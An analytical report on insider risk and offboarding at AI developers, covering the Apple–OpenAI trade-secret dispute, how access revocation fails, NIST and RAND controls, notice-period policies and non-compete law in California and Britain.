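In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu and Tan, the total is at least 13 people out of more than 400, or about 3%, which is near the low end of the plausible range for departing employees in general. But Apple could search only its own systems at that point, so it may have missed others, and its figure doesn't separate people who kept information from people who used it.

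### What the judge has ordered

After suing, Apple asked OpenAI for five commitments. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI agreed to stop using any confidential Apple information, stop disclosing it and preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's own systems. Apple then asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case is decided.

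On 31 August, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. According to Apple, an initial forensic analysis showed that other people at OpenAI also knew about Liu's continued access (The Straits Times, *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case*, 2026). If true, this would matter a great deal for OpenAI's own liability.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) summarises the differing conclusions of the two sides' forensic experts. According to Apple's expert, Liu used one of the company's trade secret files in March 2026 and told Peng in June to have Apple devices "restored", which could erase their contents. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. That finding is narrow, since an engineer could use a file about circuit boards without putting it into an AI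 system. The defendants also noted that Apple does not argue that Liu or Peng deleted or restored anything.

Judge Edward Davila declined to choose between the experts. On 13 October he ordered the defendants to hand over forensic copies they had already made, documents used in interviews with Apple candidates, and Liu's LINE conversations with Peng since 1 January. He also let Apple question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. He found Apple's concern about the loss of logs and other digital traces "well-taken", but refused its request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries in consumer hardware.

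At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The lawyers then agreed to submit terms that would make a ruling on the injunction unnecessary. OpenAI accepted a ban on using the disputed information and agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

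*OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes Apple as saying in late November that OpenAI had "already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". Apple is probably referring to an order based on the October agreement. If so, the order records what OpenAI consented to and is not a finding that OpenAI had used the information.

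Davila ruled again in late October. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that OpenAI must give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. The schedule is based on a trial beginning on 19 July 2027.

### The files OpenAI says it lost

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI told the court about a former employee who had come from Apple, stayed for six months and returned to Apple. It alleges that he sent more than 100 highly confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026) adds that he sent some of them just after midnight, Singapore time, on 2 June 2026, his final day.

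His last day had only just begun, so he was presumably still allowed to be logged in. If an employer closes accounts only at the end of the last day, a departing employee can use them throughout that day.

OpenAI evidently did not notice the transfers when they happened. It says it discovered them through a forensic investigation arising from Apple's lawsuit, and it raised the matter with Apple on 9 October, 129 days after his last day. Without the lawsuit, it might never have looked. OpenAI has criticised Apple's security, but Apple could make a similar argument about the files that left OpenAI unnoticed for months.

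OpenAI says it understands that the man presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. In the November counterclaims, it suggested that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". The evidence OpenAI has publicly described for that motive is mainly the timing. He stayed only six months, but people also return to former employers because they dislike the new job.

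Apple denies using the man to obtain OpenAI's information. It says it began investigating on the Friday afternoon OpenAI contacted it, and reported the following Monday that it could not find any OpenAI material. It asked for details that would allow a better search, and says OpenAI went to court instead of answering. A weekend's search without file names is fairly weak evidence that Apple has nothing. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's claim that the files went to the man's personal accounts, where a search of Apple's systems would not find them.

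## How access is cut off, and what is missed

Apple says a rare bug let Chang Liu keep access after he left. Former employees can also keep access without any bug, because an employer has to end it in many separate places and missing one is enough to let them back in.

Revocation usually starts when a change to the personnel record closes the person's central account. The employer then has to end open sessions, cancel keys and passwords that the central account does not control, remove permissions on cloud systems and computing clusters, close accounts with outside services, recover laptops and phones, and cancel the building badge. Software can do the first steps in minutes, but each later step depends more on someone remembering that the access exists.

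### The personnel record and the central account

Someone in human resources, or the departing employee's manager, enters an end date in the personnel system. In Liu's case, this was apparently the "sad button" that his colleague put off pressing. Security staff often learn of a departure only from this record, so if a manager enters a Friday departure on Monday, every later step starts three days late.

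Contractors may not appear in the personnel system. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to require outside providers to notify them when such staff leave or change jobs.

News of the departure then has to reach the *identity provider*, the central system that checks an employee's login for many applications. If the personnel system is linked to it, a change in the employee's record disables the central account automatically. Otherwise, someone reads an email and works through a checklist. NIST notes that in large organisations, the people who need to know about a termination sometimes learn of it late or not at all.

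Manual work still seems common. Only one organisation in four automates offboarding, according to *Only 1 in 4 IT teams automate offboarding* (Solis, 2026), though the figure comes from BetterCloud, a software company with an interest in the subject. Think Digital Partners' *Biggest cyber threat coming from inside the house* (2026) reports a survey in which 28% of UK respondents relied on manual checks, such as spreadsheets or paperwork, to validate accounts after someone's responsibilities ended, compared with 23% in France and 21% in Germany.

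### Sessions that are already open

Disabling the central account stops new logins, but it need not end a session that is already open.

When someone logs in, the identity provider checks the password and any second factor, then issues a *token*, a piece of data that proves the check took place and carries an expiry time. The browser sends this token with every later request. Many applications check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. They do not check with the identity provider that the account still exists, which makes them faster and keeps them running if the identity provider fails for a few minutes. As a result, someone who logs in at 4 p.m. and receives an eight-hour token may be able to keep using the application until midnight, even if the employer disables the account at 4.05.

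Many systems shorten the time between closing an account and ending its access by issuing a short-lived token for ordinary requests and a longer-lived one used only to obtain replacements. Once the account is closed, the identity provider stops issuing replacements, and access ends when the current short-lived token expires, perhaps an hour later. However, some applications start their own session after the first login and keep it open for weeks. The employer has to end those sessions separately, and not every application offers a way to do it.

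Giving all staff shorter-lived tokens would help, but they would have to log in more often, and outages at the identity provider would cause more disruption. Ending all of a leaver's sessions doesn't disrupt anyone else's work. A manager who is told that an account is "disabled" should therefore ask whether its open sessions have ended too.

### Keys, clusters and outside services

A programming key is a long string of characters that gives a program access without a person logging in. Engineers create keys so that scripts can run unattended, and they often create them directly in a cloud provider's system. Many keys have no expiry date, and closing the employee's central account may not disable them.

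Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that keys, tokens and other credentials multiply across the environments where engineers develop machine learning systems. They cite an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved to the hosting service GitHub contain an unprotected secret. A departing employee may therefore know a whole team's keys and passwords as well as their own. The employer has to replace the shared ones, but teams probably put this off because every program that uses an old key stops working until someone updates it.

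A computing cluster may keep its own list of users and login keys, so the company may have to end access to it separately. A company that rents machines from three cloud providers has to remove a departing employee from all three.

Outside services are the hardest to list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says most organisations cannot see the online tools that staff never connected to the central login, or the local accounts inside tools that they did connect. It also mentions personal email accounts used to reach company systems, file shares still open to outsiders, and links between services that keep passing data after the person has gone. A research team might have signed up for an experiment-tracking site with a credit card and one shared password, and the person who remembers that account may be the one who is leaving.

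### Devices and badges

An employer can usually lock or erase a managed laptop remotely, as Google locked Linwei Ding's, but the command takes effect only when the laptop connects to the internet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include remote erasure at the second of their five security levels. At the third, they add remote destruction of a device's encryption keys, which makes its files unreadable.

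Phones are harder to deal with because many employees use their own. The employer may control only the work applications, in which case it cannot access or delete a document saved elsewhere on the phone.

Building badges matter because someone inside an office may find an unlocked computer or a colleague willing to help. Different departments often manage badges and accounts, so one can stay active after the other is cancelled. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, and HID, a company that sells access products, surveyed 500 IT and security decision makers (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Only half of the respondents' organisations had a single reporting line for physical and digital identity. Cancelling a badge is also safer than trusting its owner not to share it. A colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

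### A formula for exposure

The time for which a leaver keeps access has three parts:

exposure = delay before the trigger + delay in passing it on + remaining life of the longest-lived credential

The delay before the trigger runs from the end of the person's right to access until someone records the departure. The delay in passing on the trigger then lasts until the employer disables the central account. The credential's remaining life runs from that moment until the credential expires or someone cancels it.

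These times add up because a departing employee can keep opening new sessions while the account works. A one-hour session started a minute before the employer disables the account will last another 59 minutes.

The figures in this example are invented. One employer acts promptly, recording the departure ten minutes after it takes effect, and only a one-hour login session outlasts the closed account. At a careless employer, the manager reports the departure three days late, the personnel system updates the identity provider only once a day, and nobody cancels a cloud key that has 86 days left before it expires.

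| Part of the exposure | Prompt employer | Careless employer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the trigger | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Delay in passing it on | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Remaining life of the longest-lived credential | 1 hour | 86 days |
| Total | 1 hour 15 minutes | 90 days |

Software that disabled the central account as soon as the manager reported the departure would remove the careless employer's one-day delay in passing the news on. But the key would still work until the same date, so the total would stay at 90 days. Cancelling the key along with the account would cut the total to four days. If the key had no expiry date, the exposure would continue until somebody came across the key.

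Even an employer that revokes access quickly enough to protect model weights can be much too slow to protect documents. In 75 minutes, a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 56 gigabytes. That is less than 6% of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, but more than a thousand folders of design documents at 50 megabytes each.

The formula also assumes that every step works as designed, so it would not have predicted a fault like the one Apple describes.

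### Cisco in 2018 and Opexus in 2025

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from the networking company Cisco in about April 2018. On 24 September, he entered Cisco's systems on the Amazon Web Services cloud and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines used to run WebEx Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*, more than 16,000 accounts were down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million. Ramesh pleaded guilty and received a 24-month sentence.

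The department's announcement does not identify the credential he used, but ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that it was "his AWS key". If so, his cloud key still worked long after he had left. Prosecutors said that the intrusion compromised no customer data.

On 18 February 2025, Opexus, which supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting after discovering Sohaib's criminal record. The gap between the firing and the end of access lasted about an hour. A later Department of Justice indictment describes the events almost minute by minute.

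By that account, Sohaib lost his remote connection and his Windows account at about 4.50 p.m., as the company was firing him. He tried to get back in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb was still connected and told him so. At 4.56 Muneeb blocked other users from a government database and deleted it, and by 5.52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

This is an unusually direct comparison because the company fired both people in the same meeting but had closed only one person's access. That person could do nothing on the network himself.

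The indictment does not explain why Muneeb's access survived. "Still connected" could mean that nobody had disabled his account, or that a session stayed open after the account was disabled. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* quotes the company's admission that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and reports that the company retrained its human resources staff. That suggests a missed step more than a technical quirk, though the statement is too vague to be sure. Sources also differ slightly on timing. According to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a report by the security firm Mandiant, which Opexus's breach investigation relied on, placed the first deletions during the dismissal meeting, not after it.

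Even if Opexus had closed Muneeb's network access on time, he could still have copied the files already on his laptop. At 6.22 p.m., about an hour and a half after his dismissal, he allegedly plugged in a USB drive and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, in six minutes. Opexus could have stopped him only by locking the laptop or blocking its USB ports. Three days later, according to the indictment, an accomplice wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling their operating systems.

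The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* records that Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The pleas and the verdict do not establish every detail in the indictment.

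Muneeb Akhter and Ramesh both destroyed systems that other people were using, so their employers were bound to notice. A former employee who used the same access to read a few files a week would be much harder to detect, so such cases are probably under-represented in court records.

### How often access survives a departure

In a FIDO Alliance survey published in June 2026, 94% of organisations were confident that they could end all physical and digital access within 24 hours of someone leaving. Yet 35% had experienced delays or failures in doing so in the past two years, rising to 43% in the public sector.

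The 35% is a share of organisations, not of leavers. If each organisation had 100 departures in those two years, all with the same chance of a failure, a rate of 0.43% per departure would be enough for 35% of organisations to have at least one failure. But respondents could report only the failures they knew about, and undiscovered access lasts longest. The true rate per leaver could therefore be a good deal higher, and the survey cannot show how much.

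Other recent figures are more alarming but less reliable. *48% of Former Employees Still Have SaaS Access Months After Leaving* (2026), from the software company CloudEagle, bases its headline on a survey of 1,000 chief information and security officers. According to the same report, IT departments cannot see 60% of business applications. The officers can hardly count former employees' accounts in applications they cannot see, so the 48% is best treated as a guess.

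SC Magazine UK's *Professionals Retain Access After Leaving a Job* covers a survey by the network access software vendor Tailscale, in which 68% of US security professionals said they had kept access to internal systems after leaving an earlier employer. People who have left a job are better placed than executives to know whether they kept access. But the question covers a whole career, and security staff tend to have more access than most people.

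People still cite an older figure that 89% of former employees keep access. Security Magazine's *Ex-Employees Leaving with the Keys to Company Data* (2014) traces it to a study by Intermedia and Osterman Research, which counted anyone with a valid login to an application such as Salesforce, PayPal or email. The study also found that 45% kept access to confidential data, which is closer to what an AI company would worry about. Twelve years later, neither figure is a sound estimate of current practice.

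None of these surveys covers AI developers separately. Failures are probably common enough that any large employer can expect some each year, but nobody has published a credible rate per departing employee.

### Long-running jobs, service accounts and AI agents

A training run can last for weeks, and the engineer who starts it may do so from a personal account. Closing that account when the engineer leaves may stop the run and waste expensive computing time, so the company may be tempted to leave it open until the run finishes. The run may also continue after the account is closed, using the leaver's permissions to read company data and write results wherever the engineer told it to. The company can avoid both problems by moving the job to a colleague or a team account before the engineer's last day, but it first needs a list of what the engineer has running.

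Service accounts belong to programs, such as one that launches training runs or collects data, and several engineers may know the key to the same account. An engineer's departure does not trigger the account's closure, because the account is not tied to a personnel record. The employer has to replace the key whenever someone who knew it leaves, or keep it in a store that programs can use but people cannot read. Shared accounts also weaken a later exit review, because the logs show the account's name but not who used it. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for software that learns how each service account normally behaves and flags unusual activity.

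AI agents combine these problems. An employee may authorise an agent to read email, change code or start jobs, and the agent uses that person's credentials or its own token. If it runs on a schedule with an outside provider, it may continue after the employer has closed the owner's account and collected the laptop. Its output might go to a personal address the owner set up for convenience. The Cloud Security Alliance includes generative AI integrations among the connections that most organisations cannot see. In a survey reported by Think Digital Partners, organisations still managed 21% of AI agents by hand.

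An agent can also have wider access than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe coding assistants that can search a company's whole codebase and may reveal parts of it to users who lack permission to open them. An employer that narrows a departing employee's permissions but leaves the assistant available may have restricted very little.

If each agent had its own identity, a named human owner and an expiry date, a firm could use the personnel record to find a departing employee's agents. This would not help with agents that employees set up without telling anyone.

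### What NIST requires

The relevant part of SP 800-53 is a control called PS-4, on personnel termination. When someone's employment ends, the organisation must:

- disable their access to its systems within a period that it sets for itself
- cancel their credentials, including passwords, keys and tokens
- hold an exit interview that covers information security
- recover security-related property, such as badges, keys and hardware tokens
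- keep its own access to information that the leaver controlled

NIST applies the time limit to disabling access but not to cancelling credentials, although a forgotten key can add far more to the exposure than delays in the personnel department. An organisation could disable the central account on time and still have old keys in use.

The time limit for ending access also varies widely. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets it at four hours according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, and at one hour according to myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. The shorter limit presumably applies to more sensitive systems. TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, from a Texas university, allows 72 hours under the same control. A company that says it follows PS-4 therefore reveals little about how quickly it ends access unless it also gives the number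 of hours.

NIST offers automatic notification or disabling of access as an addition to PS-4, and grokify's *PS* lists it among the controls for high-impact systems. NIST also advises organisations to consider, in some situations, disabling accounts before telling people they are losing their jobs. Opexus seems to have come close to doing this with one brother but not the other.

A related control, PS-5, requires organisations to review whether people who change jobs internally still need their old access. This matters for departures too, because an engineer who has moved through four teams without such a review may still have all four teams' permissions when they leave.

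SP 800-171 is a shorter NIST standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its second revision has only a broad requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *3.9.2*, to protect systems during and after terminations and transfers. Under the more specific third revision, assessors check that the organisation disables access, ends credentials and retrieves property, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-171 A.03.09.02*. They also check that it has defined a time limit, as myctrl.tools' copy of the assessment guide shows.

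### RAND's proposals and the AI developers

SP 800-171 matters to AI companies partly because RAND included it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 security framework. An organisation at the third of the framework's five levels implements the measures in SP 800-171 or equivalent ones, including those on termination.

At the same level, nobody has persistent access to the weights, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. This may be more useful than any exit procedure, because if the company forgets to remove a leaver, the access still ends at the next renewal date. RAND also caps the number of people who can have each kind of access, which makes the lists much easier to check after a departure than if they had several thousand names. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated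 network, and 20 may make copies.

Limiting output also reduces the damage from an account mistakenly left open. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, a former employee who still had access would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to extract a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises much larger safety margins than this calculation implies, because a compressed or partial copy might still be valuable.

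This protection does not extend to code and notes, which can fit within a gigabyte. In their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to the list of threats because the 2024 report had not included them. They call for "timely" revocation of access when employees leave and refer readers to PS-4, but don't specify a number of hours. At their third level, administrator rights also expire after each task, so they end even if nobody reports a departure, and removing someone from an access list updates every connected system.

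There is less evidence of what AI developers do. Anthropic has published a rule that two people must authorise access to its model weights. This should also limit a departing employee whose account is still open, since one account would not be enough, but the rule does not cover everything else that person could open. Court filings describe individual departures, including Google's suspension of Ding's access after he resigned and xAI's reliance on a certificate signed by Xuechen Li.

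Companies wrote or supplied these descriptions for litigation about people they suspected, so the descriptions are poor evidence of how an ordinary exit goes. An outsider trying to judge a developer's offboarding would want to know its deadline for closing a departing employee's accounts, how often it misses that deadline, and the longest that any key or session can remain valid. A company could probably publish all three without helping attackers much.

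## Restricting access during the notice period

If access ends only on the last day, an employee who has resigned can still take data for days or weeks after the employer learns they are leaving. An employer can respond to a resignation in four main ways, which differ in how much access the employee keeps and when the employee may start the next job.

| Policy | On the day of notice | From then to the last day | When the next job can start |
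|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Nothing changes | The employee works normally, and the employer ends all access at the end | After the last day |
| Stepped reduction | The employer removes whatever the handover doesn't need | Access shrinks as colleagues take over each task | After the last day |
| Immediate cut with pay | The employer ends all access and collects devices | The employer pays for the notice period but expects no work | At once |
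| Garden leave | The employer ends all access and collects devices | The employee stays on the payroll but does no work | After the last day |

### What each policy has going for it

Full access suits the typical leaver, who takes nothing. If between a few per cent and 12% of leavers knowingly break the rules, at least 88% of the people an employer locks out would have done no harm. A researcher who knows why last month's training run failed can explain it far better with the code and logs open. Full access also gives people a reason to announce their plans early, and a company known for escorting people out may get less warning. Employers can't take early notice for granted. Ding gave ten days' notice, Li gave four and Levandowski gave none.

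Under stepped reduction, the manager and the employee list the handover tasks on the day of notice, and the employer removes all other access the same day. This might include access to other teams' projects and model weights, administrator rights, and the ability to create new keys. Each remaining permission ends when a colleague takes over the task it was for. Most people can open much more than they need for a two-week handover, so this removes a lot of exposure with little lost work. It also spreads out revocation, which leaves less to forget on the last afternoon. The policy depends on someone knowing what the employee can open. The employee also keeps access to their current project longest, and that project may be exactly what a rival would want.

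Ending all access immediately is the simplest option to carry out correctly, because nobody has to decide what the person still needs. It prevents copying after notice, except from a device the employer hasn't collected or an account it has missed. Paying the employee for the full notice period makes the loss of access easier to accept, and the employee can still answer colleagues' questions by phone.

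Garden leave does everything that cutting access immediately does, and also delays the person's move to a new employer. It is the only one of the four policies that reduces the value of what a person remembers, because their knowledge becomes outdated while they wait. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, it falls by almost two-thirds over a year of garden leave, so rivals would probably have matched or overtaken some of what the leaver knew. Over two weeks it falls by about 4%, so for someone on a short American notice period, garden leave differs little from cutting access immediately.

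### When cutting access is worth it

Cutting access at notice is worthwhile if

p × L × s > C

Here *p* is the chance that the departing employee takes something, *L* is the loss if they do, and *s* is the share of theft that happens after notice. *C* is the harm done by cutting off access, through lost handover work and ill will.

Suppose that *p* is 5%, which is within the plausible range for leavers in general. Suppose also, using invented figures, that taking data causes a loss of $1 million and cutting access costs $15,000. If 10% of the taking happens after notice, cutting access prevents an average loss of $5,000 and leaves the employer $10,000 worse off. If 50% does, it prevents an average loss of $25,000 and leaves the employer $10,000 better off. The employer breaks even at 30%.

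The size of the possible loss changes the answer even more.

| Loss if the person takes something | Gain if 10% falls after notice | Gain if 50% falls after notice | Decision at a cost of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | $2,500 | Keep access in both cases |
| $1 million | $5,000 | $25,000 | Depends on the share |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $250,000 | Cut access in both cases |

The share of copying that happens after notice therefore matters only for employees whose theft would cause a mid-sized loss. For a researcher who can open a leading lab's unreleased training methods, the loss could easily exceed $10 million, so cutting access looks right even if very little copying happens after notice. The handover would also cost more for such a researcher, but probably not ten times more.

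No published study measures the share of theft that happens after notice, and the nearest figures fall on either side of the 30% balance point. Netskope found that employees who broke policy moved 49% of their files in their last 14 days. If they all gave two weeks' notice, they moved about half the files after giving it. In CERT's 2013 curve, only about 25% of last thefts fall in the final 14 days. Both figures are rough guides at best, and both count back from departure without recording when anyone gave notice.

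The share of thefts that fall within the notice period must also depend on its length. On CERT's curve, 84% of last thefts would fall within a 90-day notice period, but only if people time their copying by their last day. Someone who copies files just before giving notice would do so whether the notice period was two weeks or three months.

The same calculation can favour stepped reduction. Suppose it removes 80% of the exposure and costs $3,000. With a possible loss of $1 million, the employer comes out $1,000 ahead if 10% of data theft happens after notice and $17,000 ahead if 50% does. The full cut did worse in both cases. But the result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If the handover material is the most valuable part and stepped reduction removes only 20% of the exposure, the employer loses $2,000 in the first case and gains $2,000 in the second.

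### The engineer who left Apple for Snap

The calculation treats the timing of theft as fixed, but employees who know the rule can hide where they are going, or copy what they want before they resign. This is the main objection to cutting access at notice. An Apple lawsuit illustrates how an employee might hide their destination.

Di Liu was a senior product design engineer on Apple's Vision Pro headset. According to the complaint by Apple (2025), Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses, offered him a job on 18 October 2024. He resigned on 30 October and said he wanted to spend more time with his family and look after his health. Apple let him work the standard two weeks and keep his access. It says he would have lost access immediately if he had disclosed that he was leaving to work on another company's product.

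On 12 November, 13 days after giving notice and three days before he left, Liu allegedly copied more than a dozen folders containing thousands of files to his personal cloud storage. Apple says its laptop logs show that he picked the folders individually, and that he renamed some of them and deleted files from the laptop to conceal the transfer. He had also repeatedly visited the internal page that tells departing employees to return everything.

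*Apple accuses former Vision Pro engineer of stealing trade secrets* (Weatherbed) describes cutting off access immediately as Apple's standard protocol for people joining a competitor. Apple's own wording is broader because it refers to another company's product, which need not compete with Apple's. Under either description, whether the rule applied depended on what the employee chose to tell his manager.

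Liu later settled. He returned Apple's confidential information and paid damages, according to a filing quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple settles lawsuit with ex-employee who stole Vision Pro trade secrets*. In a public apology, he admitted that he had "dumbly" downloaded confidential material to his iCloud account during his move. The apology does not mention Snap or the reason he gave for resigning, so Apple's claim that he concealed his destination remains an allegation. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple did not sue Snap or accuse it of wrongdoing. Snap said it had no reason to think the claims related to his work there.

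If Apple had ended every employee's access as soon as they resigned, Liu would have lost access 13 days before the copying. He had held the job offer for 12 days before he resigned, and Apple does not allege that he copied anything in that time. But he may have waited only because he expected to keep his access. If he had known it would end when he gave notice, he could have made the same copy on 29 October.

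It is also unclear whether Liu hid his plans because of the rule, since people keep a new job secret for many reasons. However, Apple (2026) alleges in its later suit that OpenAI coached recruits not to name their next employer.

### Replies to the objection

The incentive for departing employees to lie about their plans is the easiest problem to fix, because an employer can base restrictions on what people can open instead of where they are going. For example, everyone who works on unreleased products might lose that access when they give notice, even if they are retiring. The employer already knows who works on these products, so it does not have to rely on what anyone says about their plans. The drawback is that the rule also disrupts handovers by people who pose almost no risk.

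In Littler's *How Employers are Enforcing Non-Compete and Confidentiality Agreements* (2026), an employment law firm's survey of more than 300 US executives, 92% of employers reported that staff had left for competitors in the previous year. Even a rule that restricted access only for employees leaving for competitors would therefore apply regularly at most companies, and an AI lab's staff would soon learn how it worked.

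Copying files before giving notice is harder to prevent, but it requires planning. The "Entitled Independents", who made up more than half of CERT's 48 cases, did little planning. Someone who copies a folder on impulse in the last week may never have thought of doing it a month earlier. An employee who copies earlier also gets older versions of the files, and may have to act before a job offer is certain.

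In the $1 million example, where half of the copying happens after notice, cutting access prevented an average loss of $25,000 and cost $15,000. If people who would have copied after notice copied before it instead, the benefit would shrink in proportion, and the cut would stop being worthwhile once more than 40% of them did so. Nobody has measured the real figure. For a possible loss of $10 million the limit would be 94%, so the objection is much weaker for restrictions on the people with the most sensitive access.

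Employees who expect to lose access suddenly when they resign may also copy files beforehand without intending theft. Those with payslips or family photographs on a work laptop will sensibly save them, and may copy a whole folder to be safe, taking company files with it. An employer can reduce this by promising that leavers can retrieve personal files afterwards with someone from the company present.

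Full pay and a routine, polite procedure should also help, because they reduce what an employee loses by being honest, but they won't deter a determined thief.

### California bans non-competes but not access controls

Most of the AI companies in these disputes are in California, where employers can restrict an employee's access as they see fit but can do very little to delay that person's next job.

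A *non-compete* is a contract term that stops a person from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide, most US states enforce such terms if they are reasonable in length and area. California voids them, with a few narrow exceptions. An amendment that took effect in January 2024 requires courts to void any employment non-compete outside those exceptions, "no matter how narrowly tailored."

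California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* makes it unlawful to include a non-compete in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell affected staff by 14 February 2024 that their existing non-competes were void. Under *section 16600.5* of the same code, a void non-compete is unenforceable regardless of where and when the person signed it, and employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce one.

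The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) checked the official text on 6 October 2026 and lists these provisions as current. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful contract term. The company also notes a newer section, 16608, on "stay-or-pay" terms, which charge workers for leaving. Employers that can't forbid a move will therefore also find it harder to charge workers for making one.

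The Federal Trade Commission tried to extend a similar ban to the whole country in 2024 by issuing a rule against most non-competes, but a court later vacated it (Smith, 2026, *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*). The law still varies from state to state.

Seyfarth Shaw's *2024 Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that, despite California's ban, an employer may forbid competing work while someone is still on the payroll and is entitled to the employee's undivided loyalty until the job ends. An employee may secretly incorporate a competing business before leaving, but may not build it with the employer's time, facilities or secrets. Employers can also still use confidentiality agreements, and Apple's suit against Di Liu, filed in a California court, was based entirely on one.

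These provisions don't give a departing employee a right to keep using the company's systems. A California employer can adopt any of the first three policies, and it can offer garden leave to someone willing to accept it. Compulsory garden leave lasting many months is more doubtful legally. The employer could argue that the person is still an employee who owes it loyalty, but a court might treat the leave as a non-compete. In practice, an employer would also struggle to hold someone to a long notice period if they can resign and leave the same day, as Levandowski did.

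### Garden leave in Britain and at Google DeepMind

British employers can delay an employee's move to a rival for much longer, because British employment contracts often set notice periods of several months. An employee on garden leave is still employed, so the ordinary duty not to work for a rival continues. Employers normally write the right to impose garden leave into the contract.

British law restricts non-competes more than garden leave, but less than California does. Under the case law set out in Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*, a non-compete is generally unenforceable unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area. The government worries that many people obey terms no court would enforce, because challenging them means risking a lawsuit.

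The best-known use of these restrictions in AI is at Google DeepMind, which has many of its staff in London. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes terms that keep some staff, especially those on projects such as the Gemini models, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers reportedly face a year of paid garden leave. One former employee told Business Insider, where much of the reporting originated, that a year is "forever in AI". Google said its terms are in line with the market and that it applies them selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

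The reports do not always distinguish garden leave from non-competes, and nobody outside Google knows how many people have such terms. The difference matters to the employee because garden leave is paid by definition, while a non-compete need not be. As a security measure, a year's delay protects Google only against what people remember or hand over after they start the new job. Someone who copied a file before resigning still has it when the year ends, though it may be out of date.

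Long restrictions have evidently not kept people from going to rivals. Fortune (2026), citing the data company Zeki, reports that Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the preceding 12 months, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, for a total of 60%. These figures do not show how many of those who left had long restrictions or how long they waited, so the restrictions may still have delayed some moves. They may also have discouraged other employees from resigning.

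British law on non-competes may soon change. In 2023 the Conservative government said it would cap them at three months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), but the courts were still setting the limits when a Labour government reopened the question in November 2025. Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses* describes one of the new options, which would ban non-competes below a certain salary and limit them to three months above it. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), endorsed a ban and limit of that kind in February. Most AI researchers presumably earn enough that the limit would apply to them rather than the ban.

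On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. Crane (2026) wrote that day, in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, that the government clearly intended to act but had not said how. The Budget later that month added little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. The promise had therefore not yet changed what employers could do.

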